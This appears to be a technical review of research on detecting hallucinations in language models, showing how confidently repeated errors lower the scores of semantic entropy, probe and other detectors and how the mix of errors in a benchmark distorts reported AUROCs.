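The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on SciQ and TriviaQA. Three of the four detectors need no training: average token log-probability, P(True), and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 0.5. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It predicts whether an answer is wrong from the model's internal activations at the answer's last token.

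The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, then the range over all eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Llama on SciQ, self-consistent errors | Llama on SciQ, varying errors | All eight, self-consistent errors | All eight, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
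| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors than on varying ones in all eight combinations. Semantic entropy's score dropped the most. It was always the best of the three training-free detectors on varying errors, but it was the worst of them on self-consistent errors in six of the eight combinations.

Its scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary too. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, the AUROC is half the share of right answers with zero entropy, because only ties add to it. A score of 0.46 would then mean that about 92% of Llama's right answers had zero entropy. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, so some errors that met the 15-sample rule must have had entropy above zero.

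The probe held up best, but part of what it learns is specific to its training dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79.

### How the share of certain errors sets the overall score

The weighted average that gave the overall AUROC in the invented example at the start holds in general. Drawing a random wrong answer is the same as first choosing a group, high-certainty with probability s and other errors with probability 1 − s, and then drawing an error from that group. So

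AUROC(all) = s × AUROC(high-certainty) + (1 − s) × AUROC(other).

The rule is exact if both groups are compared with the same right answers and each answer's detector score is the same in every comparison. Darshan and colleagues report all the numbers needed to check it for LLaDA. Their detector measures the share of disagreeing pairs among the three answers.

| Dataset | Repeated share of errors | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varied | Calculated total | Reported total |
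|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| HotpotQA | 0.699 | 0.479 | 0.900 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| PopQA | 0.651 | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.659 | 0.659 |

On TriviaQA, the detector scores 0.963 on 22.6% of the errors and 0.506 on the other 77.4%, which gives an overall score of 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.609. The detector is excellent on the first group and useless on the second, but the overall score alone would suggest that it is mediocre on both.

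The rule also shows that comparing overall scores between models can be misleading. For Dream on TriviaQA, the same detector has AUROCs of 0.511 on repeated errors and 0.881 on varied ones. Compared with its results on LLaDA, it does about as well on repeated errors and worse on varied ones. Its overall AUROC is much higher on Dream, at 0.77, only because a smaller share of Dream's errors (30.3%) are repeated ones, which it can't catch. With LLaDA's share of repeated errors, Dream's overall AUROC would be 0.59.

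The same calculation works at least approximately for Tan and colleagues' results. It may not be exact because they don't say whether their two test sets contain the same right answers. The table uses their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Self-consistent share of errors | Semantic entropy | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
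| 30% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.84 if 10% of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. It beats token probability until about 27% of the errors are self-consistent, and at 50% it ranks last. When a paper finds one detector better than another, the result may therefore reflect the mix of errors in its data.

The table leaves out the probe because Tan and colleagues trained a separate one for each kind of error. A single probe trained on a mixture of errors would give different scores, so the rule can't predict its total score from the separate probes' scores.

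### Grouping by agreement and then testing agreement

Some of these gaps follow from how the researchers defined the groups. Darshan and colleagues' study classes an error as varied when all three answers differ. All three pairs then disagree, so the detector gives its highest possible score. If two answers match, at most two of the three pairs disagree, so a repeated error always scores lower. The detector's score and the statistic that defines the groups are nearly the same quantity, with a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00.

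Across the researchers' 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varied ones. They treat this gap as a description of agreement-based detection rather than independent evidence.

Tan and colleagues' result for semantic entropy has the same problem. The detector uses the same temperature and the same kind of entailment test as the labels, so its failure is unsurprising. Token probability is also closely related to the labels, because a model usually has to give an answer a high probability to repeat it 15 times. The drops in score for P(True) and the probe are more informative, since neither detector uses the samples.

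The circularity doesn't make the low scores wrong. A detector that looks for disagreement does miss these errors, and the mixing rule holds however one defines the groups. But we can't conclude from the low scores that repeated errors would be hard for a different kind of detector to find.

Ganesh and colleagues avoided some of this overlap by calculating detector scores on one version of each prompt and measuring consistency over many versions. They tested four detectors, including ones based on token probability and on comparing samples. The scores tracked the consistency of answers across prompts more closely than their correctness.

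### Measures that don't reuse the grouping

Darshan and colleagues then kept their groups fixed and changed the detector. One new detector measures how much the words differ between the three full responses. The other converts each response into an embedding and measures the average distance between the embeddings. Neither uses the extracted answers or the matching rule that defined the groups. The ranges below cover all 12 combinations.

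| Detector | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varied errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between extracted answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Different words in full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Embedding distance between full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |

The gap shrinks but stays above zero in every combination, including when the researchers regroup the errors by entailment. It shrinks partly because the new measures do better on repeated errors. A model that repeats a false name may still change the sentences around it, and it seems to change them more than when the name is correct.

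These measures still use the same three responses that defined the groups. To avoid this overlap, the researchers took 18 responses from LLaDA to each of 50 questions per dataset, used nine to group the errors and scored the other nine. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The average gap measured by word differences was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. Measured by embedding distance, it was 0.29, 0.08 and 0.02.

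The paper reports a positive gap under every test, but 0.02 is very weak support, and on PopQA the embedding gap was positive in only 76% of the splits. The 100% figures for the other two datasets are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every split reuses the same 50 questions.

In the strictest test, the detector has access to only one response. LLaDA and Dream fill in an answer over 128 steps, so a detector can use when each word became fixed and how the model's confidence changed before that. Darshan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 21 such features.

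| Model | Dataset | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varied | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | TriviaQA | 0.631 | 0.737 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| LLaDA | HotpotQA | 0.598 | 0.721 | 0.123 | below 0.001 |
| LLaDA | PopQA | 0.794 | 0.886 | 0.092 | below 0.001 |
| Dream | TriviaQA | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.035 | 0.60 |
| Dream | HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.699 | 0.072 | 0.18 |
| Dream | PopQA | 0.645 | 0.808 | 0.163 | 0.003 |

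This is reasonable evidence that LLaDA's repeated errors are harder to detect even without comparing responses. The evidence for Dream is weaker, since only one of its three results is significant. The gap is much smaller than the raw one. With a gap of 0.1, raising the share of repeated errors from zero to half would lower the overall AUROC by only 0.05, compared with 0.21 for semantic entropy in the table for Llama above. Repeated errors are still somewhat detectable, since the classifier does better than chance on them in all six rows.

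### Errors grouped by how the model produces them

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) grouped errors by how much each answer depends on the subject of the question, rather than by agreement. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. For an obscure person, it may produce a city that has little to do with the name.

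To tell these cases apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts about facts from Wikidata, and 1,406 of the errors (16%) were associated.

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
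|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

By the mixing rule, token probability would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 on Llama's natural mix of errors. That is a respectable score, but it would not show that token probability fails on one error in six.

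This grouping is less circular than grouping by agreement, but it isn't independent of certainty. When the subject strongly influences the answer, the model tends to concentrate its probability on a few candidates, so associated errors have low entropy, much like correct answers.

Counting visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, without looking at the model, gives an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors (last row of the table). Most of those errors concern obscure subjects, so a probe could probably get much of its high score by recognising obscurity. That doesn't work on popular subjects. Among the most-viewed subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones, so about 29% of the errors were associated, the kind that is harder to detect. Among the least-viewed subjects, only about 1% of the errors were associated.

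### Certain errors against certain right answers

The comparisons so far compare high-certainty errors with correct answers in general. A user who has received five matching answers, however, needs to know whether that answer is correct. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) tested this in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* by keeping only questions on which five samples at temperature 1 were highly consistent, whether right or wrong. The mixing rule doesn't apply here, because the filter also changes which correct answers are included.

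On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each tested on three datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 after the filter. Ma and colleagues got exactly 0.5 when they kept only unanimous answers, so this filter probably kept some questions whose answers varied. In two of the six cases, semantic entropy scored higher on the filtered questions than on the full set.

Liew and colleagues propose a detector that adds small random noise to the numerical form of the question and measures how the gradient changes. The gradient shows how training would adjust each weight to make the answer more probable. They reason that noise should have little effect on a well-supported fact but a large effect on a memorised error, which depends on a narrow set of weight values. The method scored 0.70 to 0.78 and came first in all six cases, though once by only 0.766 to 0.761 over count-based semantic entropy.

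The detector needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers warn that it may flag true but rarely mentioned facts, because a model may also have memorised these from few examples. They marked answers using an automatic measure of text similarity, so they may have accepted some wrong names and dates that resemble the right ones.

### Using a second model

Because two models seldom make the same self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues added a probe that reads a second model's activations while that model processes the first one's answer. The combined score is

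score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe,

with λ chosen on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Over all eight combinations, the combined probe scored 0.81 to 0.93 on these errors and 0.89 to 0.98 on varying ones, so it narrowed the gap without closing it.

Part of the gain may come from using a second model with more knowledge. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Probes on two models with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.81 on their own, and combining them with Qwen's probe raised the score to 0.836 and 0.845. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 on its own and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the 7B model's own activations added nothing. Adding a different model seems to help a little even when it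 is small, but adding one with more knowledge seems to help more.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in outputs rather than activations. For all five models tested, when a model's answers varied little between samples, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The difference was smaller when answers varied more, which is already a warning sign.

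A second model can't detect an error that it also makes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a GPQA question on which every model chose D while the answer key had B, so either the models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

### Answering only when the risk is low

A developer may want a system that declines to answer when answering would push its error rate above some limit. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether entropy can support such a system. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical datasets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. For each target error rate, they found the loosest threshold that met the target on one set of questions and then applied it to another set.

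Semantic entropy has a weakness that AUROC hardly reflects. When Phillips and colleagues plotted Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers, many of them, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. A threshold can only accept all of those answers or none. In the invented example at the start, 50 of the 650 unanimous answers were wrong, or 7.7%. If the developer sets a 5% limit on errors among accepted answers, an entropy threshold can meet it only by declining every question, because the zero-entropy answers are already the safest group the detector can select.

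For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, none of the entropy-based methods could get the error rate down to 15% while answering more than a trivial share of the questions. Yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, the highest of any method tested on that model and dataset.

Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe that uses the model's activations just before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be right. Answers with zero entropy got a range of probe scores, so the system could choose among them. For Ministral on BioASQ, the combination allowed lower error rates even though its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.79.

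The failure depends on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone worked well for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.88, and error rates could be kept below 15% at a useful level of coverage. Adding the probe made the results slightly worse.

The probe also didn't always help a system meet its target error rate. Phillips and colleagues measured the average gap between the target and actual error rates, for targets from 5% to 30%. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut this gap from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 4.5 to 7.7 for Qwen3 4B. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise. The clustering of scores at zero entropy doesn't depend on these differences, because it follows from how semantic entropy is calculated.

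### Methods that do well on average

Simhi and colleagues propose a direct way to report this problem in *HACK*. Their CM-Score (for "certainty misalignment") is the share of high-certainty errors on known questions that a method prevents, either by declining to answer or by correcting the answer. If C is the set of those errors and M is the set of all errors the method prevents, then

CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|.

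Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them with high certainty, and a method prevents only 4 of those 20 but 70 of the other 80. The method prevents 74% of errors overall, but its CM-Score is 0.20 because the score measures only the share of high-certainty errors prevented. The strict version of the score counts an error as high-certainty only if token probability, the gap between the top two tokens and semantic entropy all indicate high certainty. A looser version requires only one of them to do so.

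Averaged over six models, methods that decline to answer when samples vary or entropy is high had good overall accuracy but much lower CM-Scores. Part of this gap is again circular, because certainty is used both to define the errors and to detect them. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, don't measure certainty, but they had the lowest CM-Scores and the largest drop from their other results. A linear probe on the model's activations had only a small drop.

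The researchers also trained a version of the probe with more high-certainty errors, which made up 65% of its training examples. This version had the best CM-Score, 1% to 5% better than existing methods. A method that declined every question would get a perfect CM-Score, so the researchers also report how each method treats correct answers.

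## Whether the usual detection datasets contain too few high-certainty errors

Whether a test set has too few high-certainty errors depends on the point of comparison, which could be another benchmark, the errors newer models make on the same questions, or the errors people meet in ordinary use. Ordinary use matters most to anyone deploying a detector and is the hardest to measure.

The mixing rule shows how much a shortage would matter. If high-certainty errors make up a share s(test) of the errors in a test set and s(use) of those in use, the published AUROC is too high by

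[s(use) − s(test)] × [AUROC(other) − AUROC(high-certainty)],

provided the detector does equally well on each kind of error in both places. In Tan and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If 10% of the errors were self-consistent in the test set and 30% in use, the published score would be too high by 0.20 × 0.42, or about 0.08. For a detector with scores of 0.92 and 0.79, the difference would be only about 0.03. A shortage of high-certainty errors therefore favours some detectors over others and could change which one looks best.

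### Comparison with other benchmarks

Detectors score unusually high on TriviaQA, one of the most common datasets for testing them. In *OpenHalDet* (June 2026), Li and colleagues ran the same detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows results for five of the detectors on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. SelfCheckGPT flags an answer when other sampled answers contradict it, perplexity is high when the answer's tokens have low probability, and SAPLMA is a probe on the model's internal activations.

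| Detector | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

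For the 8B model, all five detectors score between 0.15 and 0.33 lower on TruthfulQA. TriviaQA probably has a smaller share of high-certainty errors than TruthfulQA, but this is a weak criticism of TriviaQA, because the same would be true of almost any ordinary set of questions compared with a benchmark built from misconceptions.

The real gap may also be larger than the one in the table. Li and colleagues list more than 1,000 AUROCs, and none is below 0.5, although many are very close to it. Detectors at chance level should score below 0.5 about half the time, so the researchers probably reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. Semantic entropy can do worse than chance on self-consistent errors, and reversing its scores would hide this.

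### Comparison with newer models

Researchers first tested many of these detectors on models that are now old. According to Li and colleagues' summary, SelfCheckGPT was first tested on GPT-3, SAPLMA on OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and semantic entropy on the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. If the errors of newer and larger models vary less, the original scores overstate the detectors' performance on those models, even on the same questions.

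Chauhan's results in *DECK* seem to support this. The table gives the range of the best AUROCs from three families of detector: sample agreement, token-level confidence and judges (language models that rate each answer).

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
| HaluEval | 0.64–0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.67–0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.69–0.79 |
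| SelfAware | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.50–0.53 |

The drop on TriviaQA is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 0.04 for Llama and 0.07 for the other two models. Combining detectors doesn't remove the drop. A weighted average of the top three detectors, tested on a held-out half of the questions, scored 0.94 for Llama and 0.64 for GPT-4o.

Chauhan interprets the fall as a shift towards errors that the model repeats with high confidence. The mixing rule gives a rough estimate of how big that shift would have to be. Suppose an agreement detector scores 0.50 on repeated errors and 0.96 on all others, close to what Darshan and colleagues found for LLaDA on TriviaQA. The best agreement detector's scores of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for GPT-4o would then mean that about a third of Llama-3-8B's errors and two thirds of GPT-4o's were repeated.

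Mistakes in marking could produce the same fall. They would affect GPT-4o more than Llama, because it got only 98 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with Llama's 205. A right answer marked wrong looks to a detector like any other right answer, so the detector's AUROC on these answers should be about 0.5. If the answer key were wrong for 2% of the questions and GPT-4o answered all of those correctly, 10 of its 98 apparent errors would be right answers, and an AUROC of 0.81 would drop to about 0.78. A drop to 0.65 would require about half of the apparent errors to be right answers, which is 10% of all the questions.

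That would mean the answer key was very bad, but Chauhan's marking was also strict. On TriviaQA and HaluEval, the software accepted an answer only if it contained one particular reference text, while on PopQA it accepted any of several listed forms. The larger models scored lower than Llama on the two datasets with a single accepted text, and mostly higher on PopQA.

The AUROCs of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, follow the same pattern. On TriviaQA, they were 0.84 for Llama's answers, 0.65 for GPT-4o's and 0.63 for Gemini's. On PopQA, they were 0.63, 0.71 and 0.73. If the marking software rejects a right answer because of its wording and the judge accepts it, the judge's AUROC falls. Misconceptions that Sonnet shares with the other models would also lower it, and PopQA differs from TriviaQA in other ways too. Still, strict marking is a serious alternative to Chauhan's explanation, and it could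 be tested by checking GPT-4o's 98 errors by hand.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark answers, so their results don't depend on matching text. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT and perplexity do much worse on Llama 3.3 70B than on Llama 3.1 8B, which fits a shift towards high-certainty errors, but semantic entropy barely changes. Xu and colleagues found that high-agreement errors rose from 20% of errors on the 8B model to 53% on the 70B model. Given that rise and the gap of 0.42 from Tan and colleagues' test, semantic entropy's score should have fallen by about 0.14.

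This version of semantic entropy may not be a good test, though. It weights each of five samples by the probability of the whole response, apparently without adjusting for length. One short response can get nearly all the weight and push the entropy towards zero, whatever the other four contain. The low score of 0.71 for the 8B model also suggests that something limits how well the measure works.

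### Questions that have no answer

The near-chance scores on SelfAware look like the most dramatic sign that ordinary test sets are too easy. Chauhan counted responses to the dataset's unanswerable questions as right if they contained a phrase such as "I don't know". By this rule, 88% to 93% of the three models' responses were wrong. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5, and P(True) scored 0.33, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA.

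But an AUROC on this dataset measures whether refusals look more certain than attempted answers, not how well a detector separates true statements from false ones. There is little reason to expect refusals to look more certain, since a model can word a refusal differently each time, and some agreement detectors treat that variation as a warning sign. The phrase list also misses some good responses. For example, "Experts disagree about this" would count as a fabrication, although it may be the best reply to some questions.

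Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot for detectors that use only a model's outputs. Detectors that use internal activations do slightly better. A probe trained on Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC on SelfAware of 0.43 with the model's last layer and 0.63 with layer 8. The layer 8 result is barely above chance after a correction for testing four layers.

SelfAware is therefore poor evidence about the share of high-certainty errors in TriviaQA. It does point to a gap in test sets that contain only answerable questions, since a user can ask a question that nobody can answer and get a confident reply.

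### The usual datasets already contain many repeated errors

Under Darshan and colleagues' loosest definition, repeated errors make up more than half of LLaDA's, Qwen's and Llama's errors on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, but less than a third of Dream's. Stricter definitions lower all of these shares.

The share of high-certainty errors in a dataset therefore depends on the model being tested. TriviaQA could have too few to test Dream but plenty to test LLaDA. Adding harder or more misleading questions would change the share for both models, but it wouldn't make the two shares equal.

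Some standard datasets may even have too many errors that models confidently repeat. PopQA builds its questions from fixed templates, such as "What is X's occupation?" Chauhan suggests that when GPT-4o and Gemini don't recognize an obscure person, they sometimes confidently repeat the template's most common answer, such as "politician". People asking about someone in their own words would usually give more context, which might make this error less common.

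With PopQA, detectors also tended to do better on the larger models. If the usual datasets systematically failed to reveal newer models' high-certainty errors, it is hard to see why a higher score on a newer model would mean more on TriviaQA than on PopQA. The evidence better supports a claim about particular combinations of model, dataset and detector than one about detection datasets in general.

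### Comparison with the questions people ask

To find the share of high-certainty errors in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of questions from a chatbot's logs, with repeated questions left in. They would then pick out the questions with checkable answers, check the responses for errors, and sample the model again with the settings and tools that users have, including web search if the product uses it.

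Real questions can still form a biased sample if researchers select them for difficulty. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe HaluEval-Wild, which uses real user queries chosen because they are likely to make a model fail. They warn against treating such benchmarks as unbiased samples. The selection could explain either a high or a low share of high-certainty errors in HaluEval-Wild.

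Natural Questions is a partial substitute because its questions come from real Google searches. Simhi and colleagues found higher shares of high-certainty errors there than on TriviaQA for Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. The result held whether they measured certainty by token probability or semantic entropy, but they counted only errors on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly.

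Xu and colleagues' figures cover all errors and are less consistent. When certainty was measured by sample agreement, the high-certainty share was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for the two Llama models, about the same for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 points lower for Qwen2.5 72B. Ties between agreement scores may have distorted the last figure. Overall, these results give some reason to think that TriviaQA understates the share for real searches, but not by a consistent amount. Searches also differ from chatbot use, which includes requests for advice, code and long explanations.

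The popularity of the subjects is another reason to suspect a shortage of high-certainty errors. In Chauhan's sample of 499 PopQA questions, only 45 were about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get at least 10,000 views a month, while 115 were about subjects with 100 views or fewer. The public is more interested in the first group, whose pages each get at least 100 times as many views as any page in the second.

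Errors on popular subjects tend to be harder to detect, as Cheang and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. If chatbot questions follow page views, a test set full of obscure subjects will have too few high-certainty errors. Models also make fewer errors on popular subjects, so this argument is about the share of users' errors that are high-certainty, not how often users see an error.

### Answers written in advance

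Detector scores can also be too high, whatever the share of high-certainty errors, because some test sets supply ready-made wrong answers instead of letting the tested model write its own. A detector can then learn to recognise how the wrong answers are worded.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on six datasets in May 2026, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contained a right answer and a wrong one. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contained responses that the researchers describe as freely generated.

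To test how well wording alone identifies wrong answers, the researchers used a control based only on the text. It measures how similar the words in the wrong answer are to those in the reference answer, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. When another method scored within 0.05 of the control, they flagged its result as possibly due to the wording.

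The idea is sound, but the control has two problems. It uses the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. The published formula also gives only one similarity score for each pair of answers, which can't rank the wrong answer above the right one, so the actual calculation must have been different. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers, without the reference, would be a fairer test.

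Better evidence comes from an experiment with the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which measures how a model's activations change between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The size of this drop is uncertain because other tables in the paper give DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.91 and 0.64.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu put the inflation at up to 0.43 but don't clearly show how they derived that number. The closest match is a difference of 0.431 on MedHallu, where a combination of four methods scored 0.979 and the best individual method in the comparison scored 0.548. Because those scores come from two different detectors, they don't show how one detector's score changes when the supplied answers are removed.

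PARALLAX also reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, but its main table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Li and colleagues also got much higher scores on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 on their four main models, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX, and a probe called MIND reached 0.84 on Qwen3-14B.

The likely reason is that different models wrote the responses. Li and colleagues had each tested model generate its own. The expert labels in RAGTruth belong to responses collected before Llama 3.3 existed, so in PARALLAX Llama was probably processing responses written by other models. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty in Llama has little evidence to use if Llama didn't write the answer.

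Supplied answers can therefore lower scores as well as raise them. The table compares results for Llama 3.3 70B on question answering from HaluEval.

| Detector | PARALLAX, supplied answers | OpenHalDet, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread of activations across samples (INSIDE, or EigenScore) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The two studies also differ in their code, sampling and marking, so the supplied answers may not explain the whole gap. Supplied answers help a method that picks up on wording but can hurt one that depends on the model's own uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't support a general claim that they make detectors look better.

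Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that models assign high probability to wrong tokens, because the average log-probabilities of right and wrong responses differed by less than 0.01 nats. This small difference shows only that right and wrong responses were about equally probable. Both could have been improbable, so it does not establish that high-certainty errors are very common. The result is also weak evidence about Llama's own errors if other models or people wrote the text, because a supplied wrong answer is a high-certainty error for Llama only if Llama would have given it with high certainty itself.

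### Whether current test sets record certainty

Readers could adjust for the mix of high- and low-certainty errors if test sets recorded how certain the model was. Belikova and Rykov's October 2026 review suggests that the field doesn't usually describe its data this way. The review classifies benchmarks by where the errors come from, what types of error the labels distinguish, and whether the labels apply to a whole response, a claim or a few words. The label schemes it describes include contradictions, invented facts, reasoning mistakes and degrees of severity, but not how certain the model was.

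A model's certainty is hard to recover from collections of older data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets into 6,461 examples, each with a question, a context, a response and the hallucinated passages. It has no field for token probabilities or repeated samples. Summarisation and translation systems published between 2017 and 2020 produced 2,474 of the responses (38%), although Huang and Lane say that modern language models wrote the responses. Adding a certainty score would require rerunning each original model with the original prompt and settings, which may no longer be possible.

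OpenHalDet is much better suited to measuring high-certainty errors. For each question, its software stores the main response with its token probabilities, plus five more samples drawn at temperature 1. Li and colleagues report their results by task, dataset and model rather than by certainty, but other researchers could use the stored data to break them down by certainty without generating new responses. They could count the wrong answers that all five samples repeat, then calculate each detector's AUROC separately on those errors and on the rest.

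Two of the benchmark's settings would affect that count. Its nucleus sampling cut-off is 0.90, lower than the 0.95 Darshan and colleagues used, so more errors will repeat in all five samples. It also leaves out responses in which the model says it doesn't know. If a model declines mainly when it is unsure, high-certainty errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors than in a test that counts every failure to answer as an error.
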